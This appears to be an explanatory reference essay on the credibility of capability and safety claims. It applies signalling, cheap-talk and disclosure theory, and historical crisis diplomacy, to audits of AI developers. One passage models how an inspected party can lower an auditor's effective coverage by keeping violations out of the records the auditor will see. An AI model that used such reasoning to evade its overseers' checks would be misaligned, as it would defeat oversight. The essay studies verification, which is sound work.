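# Whether Observing Internal Processes Makes Safety and Capability Claims Credible

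## Why claims about strength and safety are hard to believe

Governments and companies often need outsiders to believe something that only insiders can see. A state may want its rivals to believe that it is strong, or that it poses little threat to them. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may want a regulator to accept that it tests its systems carefully. Outsiders have little reason to trust such claims on their own, because the speaker benefits from being believed even if the claim is false. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied this problem for more than half a century, mostly by asking what evidence a dishonest speaker would struggle to produce. One candidate is the speaker's internal process, meaning the governance, testing and decision-making that outsiders do not normally see. An observer (a rival, regulator, auditor or evaluator) examines part of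 that process. An audience then decides whether to believe the claim, often with little evidence except the observer's report.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure states that fear its lead in AI. Suppose Washington told its rivals that it had no highly capable AI systems beyond the ones they already knew about. Before a rival could believe this, Patell and Guest write, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres that could train an undisclosed system.

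Axios reported warnings from AI company staff that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in 2026 that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Readers cannot tell from this reply whether anyone follows the requirements.

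The American assurance is a capability claim, a statement about what a party or its systems can or cannot do, while OpenAI's reply is a safety-practice claim, a statement about what a party does to prevent harm. One kind of claim can be true when the other is false. A developer may run every test it promised and still release a dangerous system because the tests were poor, and a careless developer may happen to build something harmless. The two kinds of claim also call for different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can show that it *can* do something by getting it to do it once, but a claim that it *cannot* may be disproved whenever somebody finds a way. A safety-practice claim is about conduct, so the evidence for it is in a company's logs and minutes and in what its staff know.

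Many claims about AI safety are too vague to check against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), quotes Anthropic as explaining that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. Companies still do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) describes. Their practice may also lag behind their policies. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that, according to researchers Alan Chan and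 Sam Manning, the companies had in many cases not deployed internal safeguards.

### Private information and the reasons to misstate it

Private information is whatever one party knows and others do not. The political scientist James Fearon made it central to a theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why states fight when war is wasteful and some settlement should always exist that both sides prefer. He pictures two states dividing $100, each able to fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain that it would win, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

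Two rational governments could hold such incompatible estimates if each knew things about its own forces that the other did not. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because they could share what they know, agree on the odds and find the bargain. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows.

The July crisis of 1914 shows how the incentive to look tougher than one is can make an honest warning hard to believe. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, because a Russia that did not mean to fight would have had good reason to give the same warning. Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how strongly Germany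 supported Austria's plans, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor to people at home and in Britain.

A party may also hide its strength because the strength depends on secrecy. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Fearon thinks that Japan might well have shared this knowledge if doing so could have brought Russia to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement that Japan's army was good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have lowered its chance of winning. Fearon adds in a footnote that the British judged Japan's strength better than other Europeans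 did, because they had recently become its allies and knew more about its forces and organisation. This is only one case, but it suggests that access to inside information can help outsiders judge a party's strength when they have no reason to believe its announcements.

An AI developer can have reason to exaggerate its systems' abilities to investors and customers, but to play them down to a regulator whose rules begin at some threshold of danger. It also has reason to keep its methods from competitors. Its audience can't simply discount every claim, as it could if developers only exaggerated, because it doesn't know whether a given claim is overstated or understated.

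Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is close to random. This is a serious objection to Fearon's theory of war, but it does much less to weaken the point that claims about strength and safety are hard to believe. That point requires only that a speaker with something to gain would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

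### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

A statement is cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. In Fearon's model, one state can seize territory after another announces what it would fight for. If the first state took less after a tough announcement, the second would make one whatever its real intentions, and the first would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither state would gain by abandoning alone), the first state therefore takes the same amount of territory whatever it hears, at least if it does not choose the amount at random.

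Cheap talk can convey more when the parties' interests overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that when interests are shared, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, and when one side's gain is the other's loss, talk conveys no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic treatment of the cases in between, shows that a speaker whose interests partly diverge from the listener's will reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

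Suppose a developer's true safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer always wants the regulator to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. Exact reports would not be credible, because the developer would add 0.1 to each and the regulator would learn to subtract it. At most, the developer can credibly choose between two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the regulator to guess 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. A developer whose score is exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to believe 0.4, which is midway between those guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with lower scores do better with the low message, and those with higher scores do better with the high one. If the developer wants to add 0.25 or more, the lower interval shrinks to nothing and its messages convey no information. A developer that wants the top score regardless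 of the truth is in the same position as Fearon's second state.

A costly signal is an act that is easier for an honest party than for a dishonest one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, applied the idea to employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it teaches them nothing useful. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else, getting the education would leave a less productive worker with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, while either would keep 1 without it. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, which confirms the employer's beliefs. The same is true for any threshold between 1 and 2.

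A signal is informative only if it is harder for one group to send than for the other. If education took the same money and effort for both groups, both would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, a safety audit reveals nothing if its only burden is a fee that careful and careless developers both pay. An audit with a real chance of exposing bad practice can help tell them apart, because that risk falls mainly on developers with bad practice to expose.

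Spence borrowed the term "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) for evidence that people believe is tied to the hidden fact and hard to manipulate. Spence uses it more strictly, for observable attributes that a person cannot alter at will, such as age. Jervis's definition is more useful for states and companies, partly because it depends on what observers believe. Observers can be wrong about what is hard to manipulate, and a party that learns which evidence they trust has a motive to manipulate it.

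Observing internal processes can provide both a costly signal and an index. Letting an observer in can work as a costly signal, since a party in violation risks more by it than a compliant one. What the observer finds works as an index to the extent that people made the records for their own use, to run tests or settle arguments, and would have found it awkward to keep a false set. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) extends this reasoning to policymaking as a whole, on the ground that hiding policymaking makes it harder to do well. A memo written with the inspector in mind is much closer to cheap talk, as is the observer's report to the audience if the observer has its own reasons to please or to alarm.

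Economic theory covers such mixed cases. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier models of communication into cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can keep silent but cannot lie, and treats them as the two ends of a continuum. A party under observation falls somewhere between them because it can withhold some records and falsify others, and how difficult or risky this is depends on how closely the observer looks.

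### Four ways to pay for credibility

Governments have other ways to make their claims credible, and observation has to improve on them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two. Leaders can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that this distinction mixes two separate questions: whether the party bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what it does next. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost, and *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies all four to AI.

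| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example for AI in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification techniques for AI systems |
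| Reducible costs | At once | It can recover part of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek also tested these signals in experiments. Each kind could raise credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Real signals also rarely fit just one kind. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at the same time, since it uses up money and also improves the odds in a war. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium, so a publicly visible cost doesn't guarantee sincerity.

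A company can also talk about making sacrifices without making any. In the exchange with Axios, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Holding back would be a costly signal, and therefore evidence, only if the company gave up something it wanted and a less careful company would have refused to do the same.

Patell and Guest examine the hardest case for costly signals, in which a state may soon hold an overwhelming advantage through AI and wants to show that it would not use it to threaten other countries' survival. Private diplomatic assurances are cheap talk. Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive government would accept them too, since it has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until the advantage arrives. Tied hands would need a penalty larger than the gains from domination, and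 American voters may not care to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest see more hope in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the state forfeits if it breaks its commitment, though the sum would have to be enormous. Governments also change, so a sincere signal from one may be little evidence of the next one's intentions. Patell and Guest are more optimistic about milder conditions, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible and need only some reassurance.

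Observation avoids part of this difficulty. If the observer has a good chance of catching and reporting a violation, observation can make a claim credible without anyone having to find a sacrifice that only honest parties would make.

### How far a clean report should move belief

How good that chance has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the audience's belief, before any inspection, that the party complies with its commitments (or, for a capability claim, that the claim is true). Let a be the chance that a compliant party gets a clean report. For a party in violation, three things have to happen before the audience hears of it. The violation must leave a trace in what the observer may see, which is coverage, c. The observer must recognise the trace, which is detection, d. The finding must then reach the audience undistorted, which is reporting, r. Each chance is conditional on the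 step before, so the chance that all three happen is c·d·r. Otherwise the violator gets a false clean report, with probability 1 − c·d·r. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the party complies, after a clean report:

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − c·d·r))

The set-up is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented to show how it behaves.

Suppose an audience thinks a party is equally likely to comply or violate (p = 0.5), and the observer never accuses a compliant party (a = 1). The observer can see half of the places where a violation might leave a trace (c = 0.5), with d = 0.8 and r = 0.9. The product of c, d and r is 0.36, so a violator has a 64% chance of a clean report. Among 100 parties, all 50 that comply and 32 of the 50 violators would get clean reports. A clean report therefore comes from a compliant party 50 times in 82, which raises the audience's belief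 in compliance from 0.5 to about 0.61. With much better access and a more dependable observer (c = 0.9, d = 0.9 and r = 0.95), the product is about 0.77. Between 11 and 12 of the 50 violators would then get clean reports, and a clean report would raise belief to about 0.81.

Even that leaves almost one chance in five that the party is in violation. Raising belief in compliance from 0.5 to 0.95 would require c·d·r to be about 0.947, or roughly 98% at every step. Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. If an observer recognises every trace and reports every finding but can see only half of the possible violations, a clean report raises belief from 0.5 to only 0.67. If the product is zero, a clean report does not change belief at all, just like cheap talk.

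False alarms make a clean report less convincing. If the observer in the weaker example cleared only 80% of compliant parties, belief after a clean report would be 0.56 instead of 0.61. At 64%, the report would provide no information, because compliant parties and violators would pass equally often. The audience's initial belief also matters. With no false alarms, the same inspection raises a trusting audience's belief from 0.9 to 0.93 and a suspicious audience's from 0.2 to only 0.28. Two audiences can therefore read the same clean report, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to trust the party.

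The formula treats c as a fixed number, but in practice it varies because the observed party can choose where to hide violations. An observer who may read half of a company's records has a coverage of 0.5 only if violations are as likely to appear in that half as in the other. If the company knows which half the observer will read, it can keep its violations out of that half, and coverage then falls towards zero even though the observer reads as many pages as before. The observed party may also influence what the observer sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI could choose which of its staff some of its outside assessors spoke to. The formula should therefore use the coverage that remains after the party has responded to the inspection, which may be far lower than the share of records the observer can read.

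## How open decision-making reveals a state's intentions

Governments can learn about a rival's plans without inspecting anything, by reading its newspapers, following its elections and listening to its parliament, all of which exist mainly for its own citizens. Politicians competing for votes at home often have little reason to help their government deceive a foreign one, so their public statements may be better evidence than an official assurance.

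The political scientist Quincy Wright thought this openness put democracies at a disadvantage. Critics at home can cast doubt on a democracy's threats, while an autocracy can hide or suppress its divisions. Kenneth Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), replies that public disagreement weakens some threats but makes others more convincing.

### What an opposition adds to a threat

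Schultz's argument begins with a government that threatens to use force and a rival that suspects a bluff. In a democracy, an opposition party must also take a public position. Its members may have held office, and they have some access to the relevant information through the legislature. They also want to win the next election.

If a war looks likely to bring heavy losses or be unpopular, the opposition gains by speaking against it, because it can appeal to worried voters now and blame the government later. If the likely losses look small for what is at stake, the opposition does better to support the threat, because opposing a successful war would give the government a bigger advantage at the election. The rival state uses the opposition's position to revise its estimate of whether the government will fight.

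Schultz derives two effects from this. The restraining effect is that a government bluffs less when it expects the opposition to expose its weak support. The confirmatory effect is that a threat becomes more credible when the opposition backs it, because an opposition has little to gain from joining in a bluff. The opposition's support is much weaker evidence where the government can compel it. In *Politics at the Water's Edge*, Ramsay also uses a formal model to show how domestic opposition can reveal a government's private information to a rival, and argues that the message is credible because democratic competition is public.

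Schultz finds the restraining effect in four British crises: with South Africa in 1899, over the Rhineland in 1936, over Suez in 1956 and over Rhodesia in 1965. In each, the government expected opposition parties to make it hard to send a credible threat. There is also evidence that the rival governments followed British politics and drew the same conclusion.

An opposition may also constrain the government, as well as inform its rival. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, drop Schultz's assumption that the opposition cannot directly prevent a war or affect its outcome. In their model, the opposition controls political resources and uses them for partisan ends. A rival that hears dissent must then work out whether the opposition is revealing the government's reluctance or stopping a willing government from acting. They apply the model to the undeclared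 naval war between the United States and France in 1798.

### Audience costs

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) offers a different reason to believe democratic threats. A leader who makes a public threat will find it harder to back down if doing so would cause political damage at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. Elections give citizens an easy way to punish a leader who backs down, so he expected democracies to send more credible signals. Foreigners must see the threat and know that voters will see any retreat, but they don't need to see how the government reached its decision.

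Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, models the idea as a simple game. One state demands something worth 1 from another and threatens force. If the target resists, the challenger must either fight a war, which is worth w to it (a negative number), or back down and incur an audience cost of a. It fights if w is greater than −a. If war is worth −0.4, for example, a challenger with an audience cost of 0.5 fights, while one with a cost of 0.2 backs down, so its threat was a bluff. The target cannot observe w, but it has less reason to resist when it knows a is high. Audience costs can also trap a leader in an unwanted war, and Fearon suggests that this may make such leaders more careful about issuing threats.

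This argument is weakest in explaining why voters would punish a leader who backs down. Schultz observes that bluffing can be sensible, as any poker player knows, so it's unclear why voters would punish a leader for trying it. Fearon assumes that voters care about national honour. Alastair Smith instead models voters who treat a broken commitment as a sign of incompetence, but Schultz doubts that they would think less of a leader who threatened and retreated than of one who never dared to threaten. If voters would not punish a retreat, a rival that knows this has no reason to treat the threat as more than talk.

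### Do rivals take democratic threats more seriously?

Schultz's 1999 article tests the informational argument against the view that war simply does more political damage to elected leaders than to other leaders. Both accounts can explain why democracies might fight less, so counting wars does not settle which is right. But they predict different reactions from the target of a threat. Targets should resist democracies more often if democratic leaders are merely more reluctant to fight, but less often if democracies bluff less.

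The test covers 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980. Schultz counted a target as resisting if it responded with a threat, display or use of force, and he controlled for power, alliances, shared borders and the kind of demand. When he left out disputes from the two world wars, targets were less likely to resist democratic challengers than non-democratic ones. For one typical kind of dispute between minor powers, the predicted chance of resistance was 43% against a non-democracy and 34% against a democracy. Being a major power reduced resistance to a non-democratic challenger by about the same amount. When he included the world-war disputes, the effect of democracy was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

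His book reports broader patterns, from data on more than 170 countries and about 1,800 crises. Schultz estimates that becoming a democracy makes a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis, and 40–60% less likely to start one that escalates to war, or at least to force on both sides. He also examined 56 attempts to deter an attack on a protégé. Democratic defenders generally did better, especially when all the major opposition parties supported the threat. This last result bears most directly on his mechanism, because it compares threats by what the opposition did and not only by the type of government.

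Democracies might also succeed more often because they target states that are likely to give way. Schultz tested this by allowing for each target state's underlying tendency to resist. The estimated effect of democracy shrank by about 30%, a change small enough to be due to chance. This counts against democracies choosing states that generally give way. Schultz acknowledges that democracies may still choose moments when a particular target is weak, or exploit something about their relationship with it.

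In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) question whether democratic threats work better at all. They re-examined the data sets that scholars most often use to test this and found few successful democratic threats in them. They also argue that the usual measures of success do not capture whether a threat worked. In data on threats that demanded a change in the target's behaviour, they found that democracies did no better than other states.

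Schultz's own definitions support this objection. The disputes he studies begin with a threat, display or use of force, so some involve no verbal threat. In about 27% of cases the initiator made no demand to change the status quo, although he reports that dropping these cases does not affect his results. A target that takes no military action may also have ignored the challenge because it thought the challenge was empty, without conceding anything. His test therefore provides decent evidence that states respond to democracies with less military escalation, but much weaker evidence that democracies get what they demand.

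Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog reply to the sceptics that the debate wrongly treats all democracies as equally credible. This fits Schultz's mechanism, which depends on an opposition that is informed, free to speak and able to be heard by the rival. An average across all democracies could hide a real effect in those that meet these conditions. But the reply is persuasive only if researchers say in advance which democracies should be more credible. It is also hard to separate the effect of elections from that of a free press, because measures of democracy and press freedom agreed in 86% of cases in a study of 1950–92 that Schultz cites.

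### When a peaceful front is evidence

Threats are about resolve, a state's willingness to fight for what it wants, but a rival may worry more about what the state wants. Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) argues that open policymaking lets democracies show that they are "sheep", states that seek only security and have no plans to exploit anyone. A government can easily write a peaceful speech for its foreign minister, but scripting years of argument among legislators, officials and journalists would be much harder. If the government had aggressive plans, some of those people would probably have to discuss them.

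Yoder and Spaniel model a similar idea. Earlier work on reassurance mostly looked for costly actions that a hostile state would refuse to take, and treated a mere lack of hostility as cheap talk. *Costly Concealment* argues that a lack of hostility can be informative, because a hostile government that wants to look friendly must monitor its own people and restrict communication among them, which makes its policy worse.

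The model, whose proofs are in Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for “Costly Concealment”* (2022), has two players, a state whose intentions are in doubt (the sender) and its rival (the receiver). The sender knows its own cost of pursuing an exploitative policy, k, which is low for a hostile state and high for a benign one. It either cooperates or defects by pursuing that policy. If it defects, it also chooses a level of secrecy, s. The defection stays hidden with probability s(1 − t), where t is the transparency of the sender's political system. The receiver sees either a defection or apparent cooperation, then decides whether to accommodate the sender or contain it at a cost of m.

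Secrecy reduces the value of the policy from 1 to 1 − αs, so α measures how much secrecy damages policymaking. If the sender cooperates, it loses q and the receiver gains q.

| Sender's choice | Payoffs if the receiver accommodates | Payoffs if the receiver contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Sender: −q; receiver: q | Sender: −q; receiver: q − m |
| Defect with secrecy s | Sender: 1 − αs − k; receiver: −(1 − αs) | Sender: −k; receiver: −m |

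In the most relevant case, the receiver contains any defection it sees but accommodates a sender that appears to cooperate. A defecting sender then gains only if its policy stays hidden, so its expected gain before subtracting k is (1 − αs) × s(1 − t). More secrecy makes the policy more likely to stay hidden but less valuable. The sender does best at s = 1/(2α), where the policy has lost half its value and the expected gain is (1 − t)/(4α). The sender defects if k is less than q + (1 − t)/(4α).

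Let F be the share of possible senders that defect under this rule. After seeing a cooperative front, the receiver's belief that the sender has secretly defected is:

F(1 − t) / (F(1 − t) + 2α(1 − F))

Containing the sender would spare the receiver an expected loss of half this probability, because a secret policy does only half the damage, but would also impose a loss of m. The receiver therefore trusts the front if the probability is below 2m.

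As an invented example, let α = 1, q = 0.2 and m = 0.2, and let k be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If t = 0, 45 of every 100 senders defect and half of those stay hidden, so 55 of the 77.5 senders who show a cooperative front, or 71%, are actually cooperative. If t = 0.6, only 30 senders defect and only 6 stay hidden, so the share rises to 70 of 76, or 92%. Transparency exposes more of the defections and also deters some senders from defecting. The earlier formula for a clean report included only exposure, because it held the share of violators fixed.

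A state's cooperative appearance is informative only because hiding hostile intentions is difficult. If secrecy took no effort and always worked, every defecting state would look exactly like a cooperative one, and other states would learn nothing from the absence of hostile signs.

A hostile state can do best when its political system is partly transparent, because the receiver then trusts cooperative fronts and the state can still sometimes hide its policy. Suppose containment reduces the receiver's payoff by only 0.05. At t = 0, the receiver contains every sender, even those with a cooperative front, so a hostile state gains nothing from its secret policy. At t = 0.6, fronts are honest often enough for the receiver to accommodate them, and the hostile state's expected gain is 0.1. At t = 0.9, that gain falls to 0.025.

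Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's reassurances in July 1914, when its chancellor hid German support for Austria's plans. In their model, this counts as defecting while appearing to cooperate. The deception is consistent with the model, in which some hostile states escape exposure. Estimating how often a peaceful front is honest would require more than one crisis, including cases in which governments had nothing to hide.

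### Too much to hear

In the model, a cooperative state never looks hostile by accident, but real democracies often do, because their politicians and newspapers can say belligerent things that the government does not mean. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied this problem in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), using seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four of the crises still led to war. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that transparency often made matters worse, that its effect before the First World War was unclear, and that in one case a lack of transparency seemed to help ease tensions.

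In 1967, Egyptian President Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israeli politics through the press. Some reports emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements, while others described a public divided over how to respond. Finel and Lord argue that Nasser had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. He assumed he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, and a war followed that neither side had wanted.

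Britain and France were both fairly transparent in 1898, when they clashed over territory in the Upper Nile Valley. Newspapers in both countries printed unauthorised opinions and gave belligerent statements more attention than conciliatory ones. Leaders kept up secret diplomatic exchanges despite the pressure, and France eventually accepted a humiliating defeat. Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have happened, or have ended sooner, without transparency.

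Seven crises are too few to show whether openness makes war more likely overall. The design also leaves out disputes that openness settled before they became crises, which is where Schultz's restraining effect should appear. The cases do show that a rival can have plenty of accurate information and still misjudge a government, because it doesn't know whose views matter.

In the model, noise seems to damage alarms more than reassurance. With t = 0.6, the receiver sees 24 of the 30 defections. If half of the 70 cooperative senders also look hostile because of what their newspapers print, and nobody changes their behaviour, then 59 senders look hostile but only 24 of them are. The alarm is therefore wrong more often than right. Reassurance weakens only a little, since 35 of the 41 senders that don't look hostile (85%) would still be cooperative.

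Private talks may help a government decide whom to believe. Kurizaki argues in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work too, using a model in which both leaders have audiences at home. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that Soviet public statements were noisier than private ones and did less to change the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions had more influence than either. The Soviet Union was not an open society, so these findings are little evidence of what its rivals could have learned from free debate. They do suggest that governments are right not to judge each other by public statements alone.

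### Intentions are easier to read than strength

Open politics is better evidence of what a government wants and will risk than of what its forces can do. When an opposition party supports the government's threat of war, a rival state learns that politicians with competing interests both expect the public to accept a war. They may expect this partly because they think the war would be easy to win, so their agreement is also some evidence of military strength. But both parties may have relied on the same mistaken military estimate, so the rival has much better reason to believe that the government will fight than that it will win.

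The result about peaceful fronts also leaves out military strength. Senders in Yoder and Spaniel's model differ instead in how much they would lose from an exploitative policy. Even if a front convinces the receiver that the sender is benign, the receiver learns nothing from it about how dangerous the sender would be if its government changed.

Openness can reveal military facts directly, since a free press may report on weapons and readiness as well as policy. A peaceful state usually wants its rivals to know its motives but may not want them to know its weaknesses. *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006) describes a later book in which Lord warns that information about military capabilities can expose vulnerability and encourage strong states to attack weak ones. She adds that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which more disclosure would not resolve. Seeing into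 a rival's politics can even confirm that it is hostile.

### Oversight after the fact

States that need secrecy can still make themselves accountable by letting others examine their secrets later. Michael Colaresi (2014), in *Not So Exceptional*, points out that even Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, both strong advocates of open government, allowed exceptions for national security. But leaders who are allowed to keep secrets for this purpose can also keep them for bad reasons.

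*The Benefit of the Doubt* (Colaresi, 2007) uses the prospect of later scrutiny to explain why citizens tend to rally behind their leader in an international crisis, a tendency many scholars had put down to emotion. In the paper's model, the leader knows more than the public about whether action is worthwhile and might act for private reasons, such as political gain. If someone is likely to check the facts afterwards and punish a leader who acted for such reasons, a self-interested leader has more to lose by acting. The decision to act therefore gives the public some evidence that the action is justified, even while the information behind it is still secret.

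Colaresi tested the idea by relating the size of these rallies in the United States to conditions that should affect the chance of later checking or punishment, including divided government, election years, term limits and changes in freedom-of-information laws. He reports strong support for the model. But the tests concern what American citizens believed, so they are only indirect evidence about foreign governments.

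Delayed oversight works only if the records survive and a person or body outside the leader's control has the power to open them and the ability to understand them. It must still be possible to punish the leader when the facts come out, which is doubtful if the leader has already retired. The audience must also know all this at the time of the decision, because the leader's fear of later exposure makes the decision informative.

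A foreign rival also needs confidence that the overseers would punish the conduct it fears. A legislature may readily investigate a leader who lied to voters or wasted money but see nothing wrong with deceiving an adversary. Patell and Guest raise the same doubt about American voters and promises to rival states. Delayed oversight is therefore most convincing abroad when the deception would also harm or anger people at home.

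## When refusing to be observed counts against a party

A democratic government can't stop rivals from reading its country's newspapers, but an AI developer can usually keep its test results and minutes private. If it does, outsiders can judge only its refusal to share them. According to a well-known argument in economics, they should assume that a party showing nothing has bad news, because a party with good news would show it.

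If audiences always reasoned this way, careful developers would open their records without a law requiring it, and withholding records would not help careless ones. But the argument depends on conditions that often don't hold.

### Why silence should give a party away

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why silence can count against a party. Suppose a party's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The party can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot forge the proof, and it wants the audience to rate it as highly as possible. If every party stayed silent, the audience would value each at the average, 50. Parties above 50 would therefore show their proof. The audience would then know that the silent parties were all below 50 and would value them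 at 25, so those between 25 and 50 would show their proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst have no reason to speak.

Refusing to be observed counts against a party only if the party can withhold evidence but not falsify it, and could show the evidence without expense or other burden. The audience must also know that the party has the evidence, know what the party wants the audience to believe, and draw the right conclusion from the refusal.

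Claims about safety practice usually meet the condition about what the party wants, because hardly any developer wants to seem careless. Claims about capability often don't, because a party may be hiding either weakness or strength, as Japan hid its strength in 1904. A developer that won't say whether its model can help with cyberattacks may have a dangerous model or a disappointing one.

### Costs, doubts and outside evidence

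Disclosure can cost a party money even if it has nothing to hide, because it takes staff time and may help competitors. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that such a cost stops the unravelling partway. Suppose disclosing lowers a party's worth by 15 points on the same scale of 0 to 100. If everyone is silent and judged to be worth 50, only parties above 65 gain by disclosing. The rest are then worth 32.5 on average, so parties above 47.5 disclose as well. The threshold keeps falling toward 30, and parties below 30 stay silent.

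The process stops at the quality, t, where a party does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosing leaves that party with t − 15, and staying silent leaves it with the average quality of the silent parties, t/2. These are equal when t is 30. Parties below 30 stay silent, and the audience correctly judges them to be worth 15 on average. A party of quality 25 is therefore undervalued, but disclosing would leave it with only 10. The cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosure, so nobody discloses when the cost is 50 or more.

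Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines a different obstacle, which is that the audience may not know whether a party has any evidence to show. Suppose disclosure is free but one party in five has no evidence, regardless of quality. Parties with bad evidence can then hide among those with none. In equilibrium, parties with evidence stay silent if their quality is below about 31, and the audience values every silent party at about 31. If half of all parties have no evidence, both figures rise to about 41. A party that expects bad results may also prefer not to run the test if the audience can't tell that it chose not to.

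Reliable evidence from another source can make silence even more attractive. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies banks that can disclose the state of their assets before a regulator publishes stress test results. If the test is accurate enough, the strongest banks stay quiet because they expect to do well anyway. Investors then think better of silent banks, which gives slightly weaker banks a reason to stay quiet too. Quigley and Walther call this "reverse unraveling".

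In an invented case, the best parties stay silent and only middling ones disclose. A regulator approves any party whose quality it expects to be at least 60, and a party that discloses loses the equivalent of 15% of what approval is worth to it. An outside test will later give each party a score within 20 points of its true quality, with every score in that range equally likely. Suppose at first every party of quality 60 or more discloses. A silent party that scores above 80 must still have a quality above 60, so the regulator approves it. Parties above 94 have more than an 85% chance of such a score, so they do better by staying silent. Their silence raises the average quality of silent parties, and the regulator now approves those with scores as low as about 74. That makes silence worthwhile for parties above 88, then above 84, until every party above about 78 is silent and only those between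 60 and 78 still disclose.

Quigley and Walther also find that a small improvement in outside information can cause a large fall in voluntary disclosure. This finding depends on parties having to decide whether to disclose before they know the outside result. A strong party that could wait and answer a disappointing score with its own evidence would have more reason to disclose. Even so, a refusal from a developer that has done well in outside tests is weaker evidence of bad news than a refusal from an untested developer.

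### People are not suspicious enough

The last condition is about the audience's reasoning, and Jin, Luca and Martin tested it in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Reporting was free and receivers knew that the sender had seen a number, so theory predicts that senders would report every number except perhaps 1.

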